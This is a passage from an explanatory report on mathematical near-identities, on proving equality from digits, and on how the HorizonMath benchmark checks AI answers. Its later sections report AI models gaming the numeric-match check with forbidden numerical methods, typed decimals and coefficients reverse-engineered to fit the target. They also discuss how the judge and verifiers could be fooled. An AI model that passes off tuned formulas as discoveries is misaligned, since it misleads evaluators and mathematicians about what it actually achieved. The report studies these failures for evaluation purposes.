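A 20-digit check would catch this miss, but multiplying the integrand by 2 cos x makes the first miss far too small for that check to detect. Because 2 cos x sin x = sin 2x, the total may now range from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1. The fractions first add up to more than 2 at 1/113, and *A Curious Integral* (Baez, 2023) puts the first miss at 2.3 × 10⁻¹³⁸. Bäsel and Baillie widen the range in a related family of integrals. For a range of ±2, the first miss is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the expected value. For ±3 it is 4 × 10⁻¹⁴³, and for ±10,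 where the integrand has 68,100,152 factors, it is about 9.6 × 10^(−554381308).

Testing more cases of a pattern like this may never reveal the failure. If the extra factors are sinc(x/101), sinc(x/201), sinc(x/301) and so on, the value stays π/2 until there are about 1.5 × 10⁴³ of them, according to *A Pattern That Eventually Fails* (2018).

*Fun With Very Large Numbers* (Baillie, 2011) discusses a similar trap. Let P(x) be the product sinc x · sinc(x/3) · … · sinc(x/(2N + 1)). The sum ½ + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + … equals the integral of P as long as 1 + 1/3 + … + 1/(2N + 1) is no greater than 2π, which is true for every N up to 40,248. At N = 40,249, the sum and the integral differ by about 8.4 × 10^(−226577).

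A 20-digit check would miss these later failures. A simpler test is to add up the fractions and see whether the total passes the limit, which requires no integration or high precision. When there are too many fractions to add one by one, a standard approximation to the sum shows where it crosses the limit.

The probability argument also works for random numbers that are not evenly spread, as long as they stay within fixed limits. Bradshaw and Vignat use this to build a version that replaces every sinc factor except the first with Bessel functions, another family of oscillating functions. The pattern again breaks at 1/15, but by 6 parts in 10 million, so a 20-digit check would reject the false identity.

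Some broken patterns fail by a wide margin. Another of their puzzles extends a product of matrices that correctly produces ζ(2) and ζ(4). The natural next case should give ζ(6), about 1.02, but the result is too large by 0.44, so even a two-digit check would reject it.

### The cosine product

The same random numbers explain the cosine integral that nearly equals π/8:

∫₀^∞ cos(2x) · cos(x) · cos(x/2) · cos(x/3) · … dx

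The first step turns the cosines into sinc functions. Applying the double-angle formula repeatedly gives

sinc(2y) = cos(y) · cos(y/2) · cos(y/4) · …

Every whole number is an odd number times a power of 2, so we can group the factors cos(x/n) by the odd part of n. The product of each group is a single sinc function, so the whole product is sinc(2x) · sinc(2x/3) · sinc(2x/5) · …. Replacing 2x with x then turns the integral into one quarter of the 2 cos x integral above, with infinitely many factors.

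Its value is therefore π/8 times the probability that the random numbers, now infinitely many, add up to something between −2 and 2. The sum 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … grows without limit, so the total can exceed 2. This proves that the integral is less than π/8 without computing any digits. But for the total to exceed 2, more than 50 of the random numbers would have to be well toward the same end of their ranges, and the probability of that is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴². The integral is therefore only 7.4 × 10⁻⁴³ less than π/8, so the two agree to 42 digits.

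Baez considered the closeness still partly unexplained, because the known proofs of its size relied on heavy calculation. Readers of the post then supplied simple estimates. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of random numbers, shows that the probability of leaving the range is below 0.0004. Chernoff's sharper inequality lowers this bound to about 4.7 × 10⁻⁴¹, within a factor of 25 of the true value.

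A 20-digit check would accept π/8 as the value of the integral. Removing the factor cos(2x) quickly exposes the problem, because it narrows the range to ±1. The guess becomes π/4, or 0.78540, but the integral is 0.78538. Bailey and colleagues considered it fortunate that they had studied this easier integral first. Computing more digits also exposes the error here, unlike in the formula for π. Their program computed the integral with cos(2x) to 120 digits in about a minute on a 2004 computer.

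### Why the counting rule does not catch them

The counting rule assumes random values. But each value in this section is a simple number plus a correction, which can be extremely small even when the formula is short.

Changing 10⁵ to 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ in the formula for π barely lengthens it, but Calkin and Gallagher calculate that this raises the number of correct digits from 43 billion to more than 4 × 10²⁰. Whatever number of digits a checker requires, some short false formula of this kind will pass. Comparing the number of correct digits with the formula's length does not help either. If x is the cosine integral, the false relation 8x − π = 0 scores about 20 on Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer's return-on-investment measure, ten times their cutoff.

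A high score rules out coincidence, but two unequal numbers can still score high if there is a reason they are close.

### How often people meet one

None of these sources measures how common near-identities are. Borwein and Borwein included seven false formulas among their twelve because they were setting a puzzle. Bradshaw and Vignat suspect many more digit sums like theirs exist, but they mean sums that someone constructs for the purpose.

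The ten problems that Bailey and colleagues chose as typical of experimental mathematics are slightly better evidence of how common these traps are. One of the ten, the cosine product, is a trap of this kind. One in ten is not a reliable rate either, since the sample is small and they may have included the trap because it is instructive.

Their article also describes the opposite mistake, which is to doubt a true identity. In 1993 Enrico Au-Yeung, an undergraduate, added up 500,000 terms of the series whose kth term is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)²/k², and noticed that the total matched 17π⁴/360 to five or six digits. Jonathan Borwein suspected a coincidence and computed the sum more precisely, expecting the match to fail. The match held to more than 30 digits, and the identity follows from a result another mathematician had proved in 1991.

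On this evidence, near-identities are probably rare among the formulas people ordinarily work with. The known ones also tend to have warning signs, such as a very large number inside the formula, rounding, or a long product whose factors change slowly. Takahashi's integral I₀ has none of these, so a 20-digit match for it would be much better evidence than one for a sum containing 10¹⁰.

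## When does agreement to finitely many digits prove equality?

Digits can prove that two numbers are different. Interval arithmetic does this rigorously by computing guaranteed upper and lower bounds instead of rounded values. If one number lies between 1.41 and 1.42 and another between 1.43 and 1.44, they cannot be equal. Such bounds, computed to 50 digits, would prove that the cosine integral is not π/8.

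If two numbers are equal, the intervals computed to contain them overlap at every precision, so a program that adds digits until the intervals separate will run forever. Overlap doesn't prove equality, because the intervals for two very close unequal numbers also overlap until the precision is high enough. Proving equality from digits also requires a theorem that limits how close two unequal numbers of the given kind can be.

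Fractions are the simplest case. The difference between a/b and c/d is (ad − bc)/(bd), and ad − bc is a whole number, so it is either 0 or at least 1 in size. Two unequal fractions with denominators up to a million therefore differ by at least 10⁻¹². If someone has proved that an unknown probability is such a fraction, an interval narrower than 10⁻¹² contains at most one candidate, so about 13 digits identify the probability exactly.

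### Square roots and other algebraic numbers

A similar argument works for algebraic integers, which are the roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. For example, √2 is a root of x² − 2. Take the polynomial of lowest degree for a nonzero algebraic integer α, and call its degree d. Its d roots are the conjugates of α, and their product is, up to sign, the polynomial's constant term. That term is a nonzero whole number, so the product is at least 1 in size. If no conjugate is larger than B, the other d − 1 conjugates multiply to at most B^(d−1), and therefore

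|α| ≥ 1/B^(d−1)

Consider α = √2 + √3 − √(5 + 2√6). Changing the signs of the square roots produces all its conjugates. The signs of √2, √3 and the outer root can each be chosen in two ways, and the first two choices fix the sign of √6 = √2 · √3, so the degree d is at most 8. No conjugate is larger in absolute value than √2 + √3 + √(5 + 2√6), or about 6.3, and the seventh power of that sum is about 390,000. If α were not zero, its absolute value would therefore be at least 2.5 millionths. A calculator gives 3.14626437 for both √2 + √3 and √(5 + 2√6), so α is far smaller than that and must be exactly 0. Squaring √2 + √3 confirms this.

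The bound is usually pessimistic. The sums √10 + √11 and √5 + √18 are about 6.47890 and 6.47871, so they differ by about 0.0002, but the formula guarantees only a difference of at least about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

The bound also weakens quickly as formulas grow. *Finding Closed Quasigeodesics on Convex Polyhedra* (2020) uses a bound of this type to compare numbers exactly while tracing paths on solids. For an expression with c operations and roots of degree up to k, the exponent can be as high as kᶜ. Twenty square roots could raise the exponent to about a million, and with B = 10 a proof would then need about a million digits. A 20-digit match is enough for B = 10 only if the exponent is no more than about 20.

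Equality is harder to prove for numbers computed from Taylor series, and the quasigeodesics paper offers no comparable bound for them. Logarithms are a partial exception, because Baker's theorem gives a lower limit on the size of any nonzero whole-number combination of logarithms of algebraic numbers. *Root Separation for Trinomials* (2017) points out that a program can therefore quickly find the sign of a two-term polynomial at a fraction, even when the exponents are enormous. Comparing two huge powers amounts to comparing their logarithms, and the program can use Baker's theorem to determine how many digits it needs.

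### Checking coefficients instead of decimals

Some identities reduce to a finite check of exact whole numbers. Important examples are identities between modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions that can be written as power series a₀ + a₁q + a₂q² + …. Two numbers called the weight and the level describe the symmetry. By Sturm's bound, two forms of the same weight k and the same level are identical if their coefficients agree up to the power km/12, where m is a whole number that depends on the level. This is because a nonzero modular form can have only a limited number of zeros. If two different forms agreed up to that power, their difference would have too many zeros at q = 0.

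For Jacobi's four-square theorem, the check is very short. The theorem gives the number of ways to write n as a sum of four squares, counting different orders and signs separately, as 8 times the sum of the divisors of n that are not multiples of 4. For n = 7 this is 8 × (1 + 7) = 64. The true counts are the coefficients of one power series and the formula's values are the coefficients of another, both with constant term 1. Both series are modular forms of weight 2 and level 4, for which m = 6, so the bound is 2 × 6/12 = 1 and only the coefficients up to q need to agree. Both begin 1 + 8q, which proves the formula for every n. A late failure like those in the Borweins' digit sums is impossible here, but someone must first prove that both series are such modular forms.

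The Wilf–Zeilberger method does something similar for hypergeometric sums, in which the ratio of neighbouring terms is a fraction of polynomials. Take the identity

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,n) = 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Let F(n,k) = C(n,k)/2ⁿ, so that the claim becomes that F(n,k), summed over k, is always 1. The proof rests on a certificate, which is a fraction of polynomials that an algorithm finds. Here it is

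R(n,k) = −k/(2(n − k + 1))

Define G(n,k) = R(n,k) · F(n,k). Then

F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k)

Dividing this equation by F(n,k) verifies it, because both sides become (2k − n − 1)/(2(n − k + 1)). Summing the equation over all k makes the terms on the right cancel in pairs, so the sum of F stays the same when n increases by 1. The sum is 1 at n = 0, so it is 1 for every n. The proof needs only one numerical value, the sum at n = 0.

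When no certificate this simple exists, Zeilberger's algorithm looks for a rule that connects successive sums. For example, the sum S(n) of the squares C(n,k)² over k = 0, ..., n satisfies (n + 1)S(n + 1) = (4n + 2)S(n). C(2n,n) satisfies the same rule, and both equal 1 at n = 0, so they are equal for every n ≥ 0.

### What a gap bound adds to PSLQ

PSLQ searches for integer relations among constants using rounded decimal values. In *The PSLQ Algorithm for Empirical Data*, Feng, Chen and Wu (2017) studied when its output must be exact. They assume a gap bound δ, which means that every integer combination of the constants with coefficients in the allowed range is either zero or larger than δ in absolute value. Any such combination smaller than δ in absolute value must therefore be zero, so it is an exact relation.

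Rounding complicates this, because a combination can be tiny for the rounded inputs and larger for the true constants. Their theorem controls that error. Scale the n constants so that their squares add up to 1, and suppose PSLQ returns a relation whose coefficients have squares adding up to less than M². Its value for the true constants is below ε if the inputs are accurate to within

ε/(16MCn^(3/2))

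and the program stops at a matching threshold. C is an explicit constant, less than 8 for a list of five numbers. Choosing ε no larger than δ turns the output into a proof.

One of their examples is a double integral t that satisfies

t − 5 + 4 log 2 − 16(log 2)² + π² = 0

With coefficients up to 16 there are about 39 million combinations of the five constants, and an exhaustive search put the gap, the smallest nonzero size among them, at about 6.4 × 10⁻⁶. Their theorem guarantees that inputs accurate to 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ keep the error below 10⁻⁶, and PSLQ found the relation in 30 rounds. This demonstrates the error control but does not independently prove the relation, because the gap bound relies on already knowing that the relation is true. A numerical search can show that every other combination is at least 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ in size, but not that the remaining one is exactly zero.

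For algebraic numbers, theory can provide a gap bound. Feng and colleagues also recovered the degree-20 polynomial of 1/(⁵√3 + ⁴√2), whose largest coefficient is 7,440. The usual rule of thumb is to multiply the number of constants by the number of digits per coefficient, which gives 82 digits here. PSLQ failed to find the polynomial at that precision but succeeded with inputs accurate to about 98 digits.

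They say that without a gap bound, it is an open problem to determine in finitely many steps whether a returned relation is exact. They found that PSLQ kept returning the same relation as the precision rose, which they consider strong evidence that the relation is exact. But the false relation 8x − π = 0 for the cosine integral x would also persist through many increases in precision before it failed.

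Rounding can also make a failed search misleading. PSLQ's lower bound on the size of any undiscovered relation holds in exact arithmetic. But *Extending the PSLQ Algorithm to Algebraic Integer Relations* (Skerritt and Vrbik, 2018) points out that programs use rounded arithmetic, and numerical error may hide a relation that exists.

### Richardson's theorem concerns functions

Richardson's theorem of 1968 is about expressions in a variable x. They are built from x, the rational numbers, π and log 2 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and substitution of one expression into another, using the exponential, sine and absolute-value functions. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all x. Because it concerns functions rather than individual numbers, it does not prove that no program can decide whether two closed-form numbers are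 equal.

Without the absolute value, Richardson's argument shows only that no algorithm can decide whether an expression is ever negative. Adding it turns that question into one about equality, because |f| and f are the same function exactly when f is never negative. *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025) recounts that including the absolute value made the result somewhat controversial at the time.

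Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, sketches a modern proof. Start with a polynomial p in several variables with whole-number coefficients, and form

−2 + 4p² + G · (sin² πx₁ + … + sin² πxₙ)

where G is a polynomial with very large positive values. The sines vanish only when every variable is a whole number. If p = 0 has a whole-number solution, the expression equals −2 there. If it has none, a suitable G keeps the expression above 1 everywhere. A program that could always decide between these cases could also decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, and Matiyasevich, building on work by Davis, Putnam and Robinson, proved that no program can. A further substitution reduces the several variables to one.

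Poonen mentions automatic homework graders, which sometimes have to decide whether two expressions define the same function. A few HorizonMath tasks raise the same problem because they ask for a general formula, but most ask for a single constant. Richardson's theorem does not apply to constants, because they contain no variable that could encode a polynomial equation. Moreover, only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. For any single yes-or-no question, some program prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which program does.

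### What Schanuel's conjecture would settle

Deciding whether a constant made from exponentials and logarithms is zero is a separate problem. Poonen gave a short example that was unsolved in 2012, which is to decide for which fractions r, s and t

e^(eʳ) + eˢ + t = 0

With r = s = 1, the question is whether eᵉ + e, about 17.8725, is rational. Computing enough digits would rule out any given wrong fraction, but no finite number of digits could prove that the sum equals a particular fraction.

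Schanuel's conjecture would imply that eᵉ + e is irrational. The conjecture is that if complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ have no integer relation among them, then at least n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ and e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ) are algebraically independent. This means that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients is zero when evaluated at those n numbers. For z₁ = 1 and z₂ = e, the four numbers are 1, e, e and eᵉ, so e and eᵉ would have to be algebraically independent, and their sum could not be rational.

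The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem already proves the conjecture when the exponents are algebraic. It reduces the question of whether e^(√2) · e^(√3) equals e^(√(5 + 2√6)) to the algebraic question above, which eight decimals settled.

As Chow reports, Richardson also devised a test for whether a number built from exponentials, logarithms and roots is zero. Whenever the test stops, its answer is correct, and Richardson proved that it always stops if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that if the conjecture is true, a much larger class of statements about real numbers and exponentials is also decidable.

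The conjecture was still unproved in November 2026, when D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) assumed it in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* to prove a result about the common zeros of sums of exponentials. They also cite an example by Montgomery in which two such sums come arbitrarily close to each other along a sequence of points without being equal at any of them. Closeness alone therefore cannot prove that two such sums are equal at a point.

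Chow notes that a fixed number of steps, starting from 0 and using arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms, can produce only finitely many numbers, so there is a smallest difference between unequal ones. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, Richardson's test could in principle find this difference by comparing every pair. But this difference would be far too small to be useful. For example, the number 1 + e^(−e^(eᵉ)) is short to write down, yet it agrees with 1 for more than 1.6 million decimals.

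### Which benchmark answers could digits certify?

HorizonMath compares 20 digits, or fewer if the reference value has fewer verified digits. Agreement to that many digits could prove an answer correct if the target were known to be a fraction with a limited denominator or an algebraic number of low degree. Rational expressions in π, such as (π² − 1)/(π − 1), can be compared without digits. *Finite models for positive combinatorial and exponential algebra* (2024) explains that ordinary algebra decides whether two such expressions are equal, because π is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients.

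Proving equality for formulas with general exponentials and logarithms would require Schanuel's conjecture, and even then agreement to a fixed 20 digits would not be enough. The conjecture does not cover most of the special functions the benchmark allows, such as gamma functions and elliptic integrals.

The larger obstacle is usually the target, which is typically given as an integral or an infinite series. No gap bound applies until someone proves what kind of number the target is. Wang and colleagues also exclude classes of problem that standard methods such as PSLQ and symbolic integration can solve, which probably removes many of the targets for which agreement to finitely many digits could prove equality.

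Digits can still finish a proof that a derivation has started. Suppose someone had proved that Takahashi's integral has the form

I₀ = a · Γ(1/4)²/√π + b · Γ(3/4)²/√π

where a and b are multiples of 1/8 between −2 and 2. That leaves 1,089 candidates, and no two of them are closer together than 0.026. Knowing I₀ to within 0.01 would then be enough to prove that a = 1/8 and b = 1. But establishing the form of I₀ takes most of the work in the derivation that Wang and colleagues print.

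## How often do AI systems submit matching numbers that are not discoveries?

On HorizonMath, most answers that passed a numerical test were not discoveries. The compliance judge rejected 147 passing answers from eight AI models for breaking the rules on form. The same models had 43 answers accepted, but 30 of those were for problems whose solutions mathematicians already knew. The other 13 amount to six new results, because several models solved the same problems.

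Wang and colleagues published these figures in a working draft. They are the best evidence in this report on how AI systems behave under a numeric-match check, but it is unclear how many digits the rejected answers matched, and nobody has measured how often the judge was right.

### How HorizonMath checks an answer

Each model normally gets one attempt at each problem and replies with a short Python function. For a closed-form problem, the prompt defines the target, gives at most five significant figures of its value and lists the forbidden methods. For I₀, these were numerical integration, truncated series, typing in the decimals and rewriting the integral as another integral.

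A program runs the function and compares the result with the reference value to 20 digits, or to the number of verified digits if there are fewer than 20. If the target is known to only eight digits, a match provides about 27 bits of evidence, so fairly short false formulas could pass.

In March 2026, scripts in the public repository of Wang and colleagues computed most of the reference values, and the rest came from published papers. Anyone proposing a new closed-form problem had to supply either a script accurate to at least 50 digits or a reliable published value. Eight of the 101 problems then in the collection were classed as possibly unsolvable. If a target has no closed form, any formula the checker accepts for it is a false positive.

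The compliance judge is Gemini 3.1 Flash, a language model from Google. It checks the submitted code against a rubric of eight rules. To reject an answer, it has to identify the rule the code breaks and the feature that breaks it. It must also reject answers to the wrong question, such as a single number where the problem requires a formula in a variable.

### Correct values in a forbidden form

Most of the rules target code that computes the right number without giving a closed form. Numerical integration is the clearest example. One problem asked for an integral that gives the pressure of a relativistic gas, and a model submitted its own integration routine, which repeatedly halved the step size.

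Root-finding is similar. For the problem labelled as the 3-core threshold, which concerns when a large random network first contains a group whose members each have at least three neighbours inside it, a model submitted Halley's method. This method starts from a guess x for a root of f and replaces it with

x − 2f·f′/(2f′² − f·f″)

Each step roughly triples the number of correct digits, so a guess with one correct digit can reach 27 after three steps.

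The rubric also forbids infinite series, products and limits that the code leaves to a numerical routine. One model answered a question about the thermal boson function, which physicists use for particles at high temperature, with

−y · (K₂(a)/1² + K₂(2a)/2² + K₂(3a)/3² + …)

where K₂ is a Bessel function. It then called a library routine to add up the series. This is a standard expansion of the function, so the answer was right, but it was not the finite expression the problem asked for.

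Cutting a series off after many terms doesn't make it acceptable. The rubric's example is a loop that adds 10,000 terms. A real submission, for the rate law of a light-driven chemical reaction, combined a truncated series with Newton's method, a root-finding method. A finite sum is acceptable if the problem fixes its length, as when a formula for general n has n terms.

The rule against restating the definition is harder to apply, because the verdict depends on how the problem defines the number as well as on the formula. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of 1/(n⁵ · C(2n,n)) over n = 1, 2, 3, …. This sum is hypergeometric, so a single call to a library function returns its value. The rubric rejects that call as a change of notation. But if a different problem defined the same number by an integral, the same call could count as a genuine closed form.

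A circular identity uses a function that already has the target built into it. The rubric's example is computing Euler's constant γ from an incomplete gamma function. To see how this works, let Γ(0,x) be the integral of e^(−t)/t from x to infinity. For small x it equals −γ − log x + x − …, so

30 log 10 − Γ(0, 10⁻³⁰)

agrees with γ to about 30 decimals. It is also a near-identity, because it falls short of γ by 10⁻³⁰. A 20-digit check would accept it.

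### Wrong formulas tuned to the digits

The other two rules concern answers that contain the target's digits in some disguise. The simplest such answer is a typed decimal, such as the rubric's example of ζ(3) written out to 38 decimals (1.2020569…). The same rule covers a fraction whose denominator is a power of ten, an enormous unexplained whole number, a continued fraction or a high-degree algebraic number, if its apparent purpose is to store known digits.

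The last rule covers fitted parameters. Its example of a suspiciously specific value is √30261/26, one of the six square-root formulas that all round to 6.69065. It also covers tiny correction terms with odd coefficients, such as (173/4)q¹⁸.

Models did submit formulas that closely matched a number but were not discoveries. For the four-dimensional Watson integral, a number from the study of random walks, one model offered a hypergeometric value divided by 4, plus π/104. The judge rejected π/104 as an arbitrary correction. The formula is false, since it gives 0.30986672 and the integral is about 0.30986678.

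Another model tried to express a box integral, which by its label is the average distance from a corner of a six-dimensional cube to a random point inside. Its answer was

E + (11/146)(K − E) + L/1813961

where E, K and L are quantities from earlier in the code. Nothing about a cube suggests the number 1813961, and the judge rejected the coefficients as reverse-engineered.

Computing more digits would separate most of these false formulas from the correct values in the previous group, because a tuned formula or a typed decimal eventually stops matching the target. Most of the benchmark's reference values come from scripts, so this test would take little effort to run on the rejected answers. Wang and colleagues do not report such a breakdown, so the number of false formulas among the 147 is unknown.

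The paper prints seven real submissions that were rejected. Four compute the target by a forbidden procedure, two are tuned formulas, and one replaces an integral over a seven-dimensional cube with a weighted sum of three square roots. These were chosen as illustrations, so the proportions may be quite different in the full set of rejections.

### The counts and their denominators

The table shows the rejected answers beside the accepted ones. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because Wang and colleagues ran it once inside Codex, OpenAI's tool for letting a model write and run code, and once on its own at its highest effort setting. They also tested a ninth model, Kimi K3, but do not report how many of its answers were rejected.

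| Model | Passed the numerical test, rejected on form | Accepted | Accepted on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 50 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

One passage in the draft credits GPT-5.6 Sol Max with 15 solved problems instead of 13. The correct figure is almost certainly 13, the sum of seven known problems and six unsolved ones. It also matches the draft's data on token use. The model used an average of 37,100 tokens (chunks of text) per problem, or about 4.19 million over 113 problems, and dividing that total by the draft's figure of 322,000 tokens per solved problem gives 13.

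Four of the six new results are closed forms: the fifth moment of the Airy function (the integral of its fifth power from 0 to infinity), two quality factors for spherical modes of electromagnetic radiation, and I₀. The other two are constructions: the arrangement of 128 thin triangles and a better upper bound on Ramsey numbers. Wang and colleagues report that experts verified all six. An earlier version, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, had three new results, all from GPT-5.4 Pro.

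Many of the 113 problems ask for constructions and have no target number to match, so dividing the rejected answers by 113 would understate the rate among problems that do. In March 2026, 59 of the 101 problems used the numeric-match check. If none of those has since been removed or reclassified, between 59 and 71 of the 113 problems use it now. The 50 rejected answers from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex would then amount to 70 to 85 percent of these problems, and those from Kimi K2.6 to about 6 or 7 percent.

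The rate at which numerical matches fail to be discoveries should be measured as a share of all matches. The eight models together had 190 rejected or accepted answers, and the judge rejected 77 percent of them. The share was 84 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro and 55 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol Max. These shares would be somewhat higher without the accepted constructions, which matched no number.

This calculation assumes that the rejected answers passed the same 20-digit test as the accepted ones, which is doubtful. Wang and colleagues say their printed examples passed an "initial numerical screen", but the formula with π/104 matches only seven decimals. The box-integral formula contains three fitted whole numbers that take about 33 bits to write down, so fitting them would normally give about ten matching digits. The approximation with three square roots is even cruder and would normally match only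 a few digits. The 20-digit test alone would therefore have rejected at least one of the seven examples, and probably three.

If the same loose screen produced the 147, some of those answers could never have fooled the full check. Other answers in a permitted form may have passed the loose screen but failed at 20 digits, and these would belong in the denominator but appear in neither column. The 77 percent figure is best read as a rough estimate of how often a numerical screen alone would have been misleading.

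The counts also don't rank the models by honesty. Wang and colleagues connect the high counts for the GPT models with a greater willingness to attempt problems. A model that gives up or gets the number wrong never reaches the rejected column. In one reasoning trace they print, a model writes "I'm going to fail. But I must output something" and submits a sum of three special-function values that it calls a guess. That answer follows the rules on form but fails the numerical comparison, so it isn't counted in the rejected column.

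Many of the rejected answers also used methods that were easy to see. Code that calls a library routine to sum an infinite series violates the instructions, but a reader can see what it does. An answer like L/1813961 is more worrying because it looks like a formula, and nothing in it shows that it is only an approximation.

### Does hiding the digits help?

Wang and colleagues show the system at most five significant figures of the target to discourage fitting. This would work well against a system that knew nothing else about the target, because a false formula fitted to five digits would have about one chance in 10¹⁵ of matching the next fifteen.

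But the prompt also has to define the target, so a model that can run Python can evaluate the integral to 100 digits and fit a formula to those. The box-integral answer shows that at least one model had more digits than the prompt gave it. The average distance there is about 1.39, so the prompt's five significant figures leave an uncertainty of about 0.00005. The term L/1813961 is smaller than that unless L is greater than about 90, so the model could not have chosen that coefficient from the prompt's digits alone.

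A model's access to computing tools therefore matters more than the number of digits in the prompt. When the benchmark's standard program tested OpenAI models directly, it gave them a code-execution tool, according to Wang and colleagues' repository. Inside Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol had 50 answers rejected on form, against 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol Max, and solved three fewer problems. This fits the idea that tools make forbidden answers easier to produce, but the effort settings also differed and each setup had only one run, so the comparison can't show that the tools were the cause.

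The reference values are public as well. The repository stores them in the same file as the problems, and in March 2026 the project page for *HorizonMath* showed ten digits of the fifth Airy moment. A model with internet access could look them up, though there is no evidence that any did. Keeping the values secret would achieve little, for the same reason that showing five digits achieves little.

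A model can also use the few digits in the prompt legitimately, to check a formula it has worked out. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked out that the fourth Airy moment should be log 3/(24π²), evaluated this by hand as 0.00464 and compared it with the value in the prompt. The formula was correct. Mathematicians routinely use decimals this way, and Wang and colleagues give that as their reason for including any digits.

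A better defence would be to compare the number of digits a formula matches with the formula's length, as Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer do for integer relations. If the target value were known to 100 places, a model could still tune a formula to match them all, but the fitted coefficients would need about 100 digits in total, which a program could measure directly. At present the judge decides, using a rubric that covers only whether coefficients look "arbitrary".

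### How reliable is the judge?

Wang and colleagues call their approach "extremely robust" but do not report an error rate. They argue that the judge cannot have wrongly accepted anything, because I₀ was the only answer that had passed both checks, and an expert in applied mathematics had confirmed it. Since they wrote that, three more closed forms for unsolved problems have passed, and experts have verified those too.

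The evidence on wrong acceptances is encouraging but limited. If all 147 rejections were correct and the judge accepted no bad answers, it made no mistakes on 147 bad answers. If those answers were also independent, this would suggest that the judge accepts fewer than about 2 percent of bad answers, at 95 percent confidence. But the answers are far from independent, and much of the judging was easy, since a call to an integration routine is obvious in a few lines of code. A carefully tuned formula would be a harder test, and the draft gives no count of how many the judge saw.

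Wrong rejections could be more common than wrong acceptances, and they would be harder to notice. Experts examined the answers that passed, but the draft describes no independent review of the 147 rejected answers, which would include any correct closed form that the judge mistook for a numerical fit. A formula like the eleven-term one for E₅ that Borwein and Crandall reported could be wrongly rejected, because it has coefficients such as 1,984 and 1,272, and the rubric lists "unexplained large coefficients" as a warning sign. Under the rubric, the judge should not reject a formula merely because it is unproven or unfamiliar, but applying that advice takes mathematical judgement.

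Neither filter could catch some false formulas. If a problem asked for the value of Bailey and Borwein's cosine integral, the incorrect answer π/8 would pass the 20-digit test. It would also satisfy the rubric, because it contains just one familiar constant and one small whole number. The judge decides whether an expression has an acceptable form but has no way to determine whether two numbers are equal.

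Measuring the judge's accuracy would not be difficult. Someone could give it a few hundred answers whose status is known, including true formulas with ugly coefficients and tuned formulas with tidy ones, and count how often it rejects true formulas or accepts tuned ones. General assessments of language models as mathematical judges are a poor substitute for this test. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched *FrontierMath*'s collection of unsolved problems, it considered AI grading of advanced mathematics too inaccurate to rely on. That assessment concerned written arguments, and models older than most of those in the table. Spotting an integration routine is much easier than refereeing a paper, but deciding whether a strange coefficient has a reason behind it may be nearly as hard as refereeing.

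### Epoch AI's objections

*OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) gives Epoch AI's objections to checks of this type. A numerical match is evidence but not proof. Whether the result is sound depends on hand-written programs and filters, including HorizonMath's judge. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so they don't fit the format. A program can confirm that an object works but usually can't confirm that no such object exists, which leaves some tasks with no possible solution.

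Wang and colleagues accept the point about proof and say the judge may sometimes accept subtle loopholes. Epoch AI has had trouble with hand-made checkers too. Its collection FrontierMath: Open Problems pairs each unsolved question from working mathematicians with a custom program, called a verifier, that tests proposed solutions. On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity".

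One of the two problems asked for a surface with a large number of singular points. The other asked for an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that it can be untied by passing one strand through another once. A program can run a proposed algorithm on a list of knots, but success on the list does not prove that the algorithm works on every knot. The withdrawals show that the verifiers were unreliable, but Epoch AI did not say that either had accepted a wrong answer. In September, Epoch AI removed a third problem because the counterexample it asked for might be too large for the verifier to handle.

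These problems came to light even though, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the staff test each verifier on related problems with known solutions and review its code, partly with the help of AI. They also allow verifiers that give strong numerical evidence without proof. For example, a verifier might require the factors of very large numbers within a time limit that no known method could meet. Success would strongly suggest a new factoring method but would not prove that the method always works. Epoch AI adds a solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

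Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems in its older FrontierMath set, even though those problems have known answers. HorizonMath's reference values are easier to recompute than the answers to research-level questions, and most of them have public scripts, so there is no reason to expect such a high error rate there.

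Wang and colleagues' main argument for HorizonMath's approach is that formal proof and human review take a lot of work to apply to many problems, whereas a numerical comparison is fast and needs no expert. They also argue that a theorem has to begin as an accurate conjecture, so a test that finds good conjectures is useful even if it proves nothing.

The argument about cost is weaker than it was. Adamczewski had AI models settle open conjectures with proofs written in Lean, at an average cost of $6 to $10 per settled conjecture, depending on the model. Those conjectures are about sequences of whole numbers and are unusually easy to state formally. The problems in HorizonMath involve Bessel functions, elliptic integrals and physical models, and stating and proving results about them in Lean would probably take much more work. Epoch AI itself chose custom programs over Lean for FrontierMath: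 Open Problems, partly because some of the mathematics was hard to formalize and partly because it suspected Lean had bugs that AI systems could exploit.

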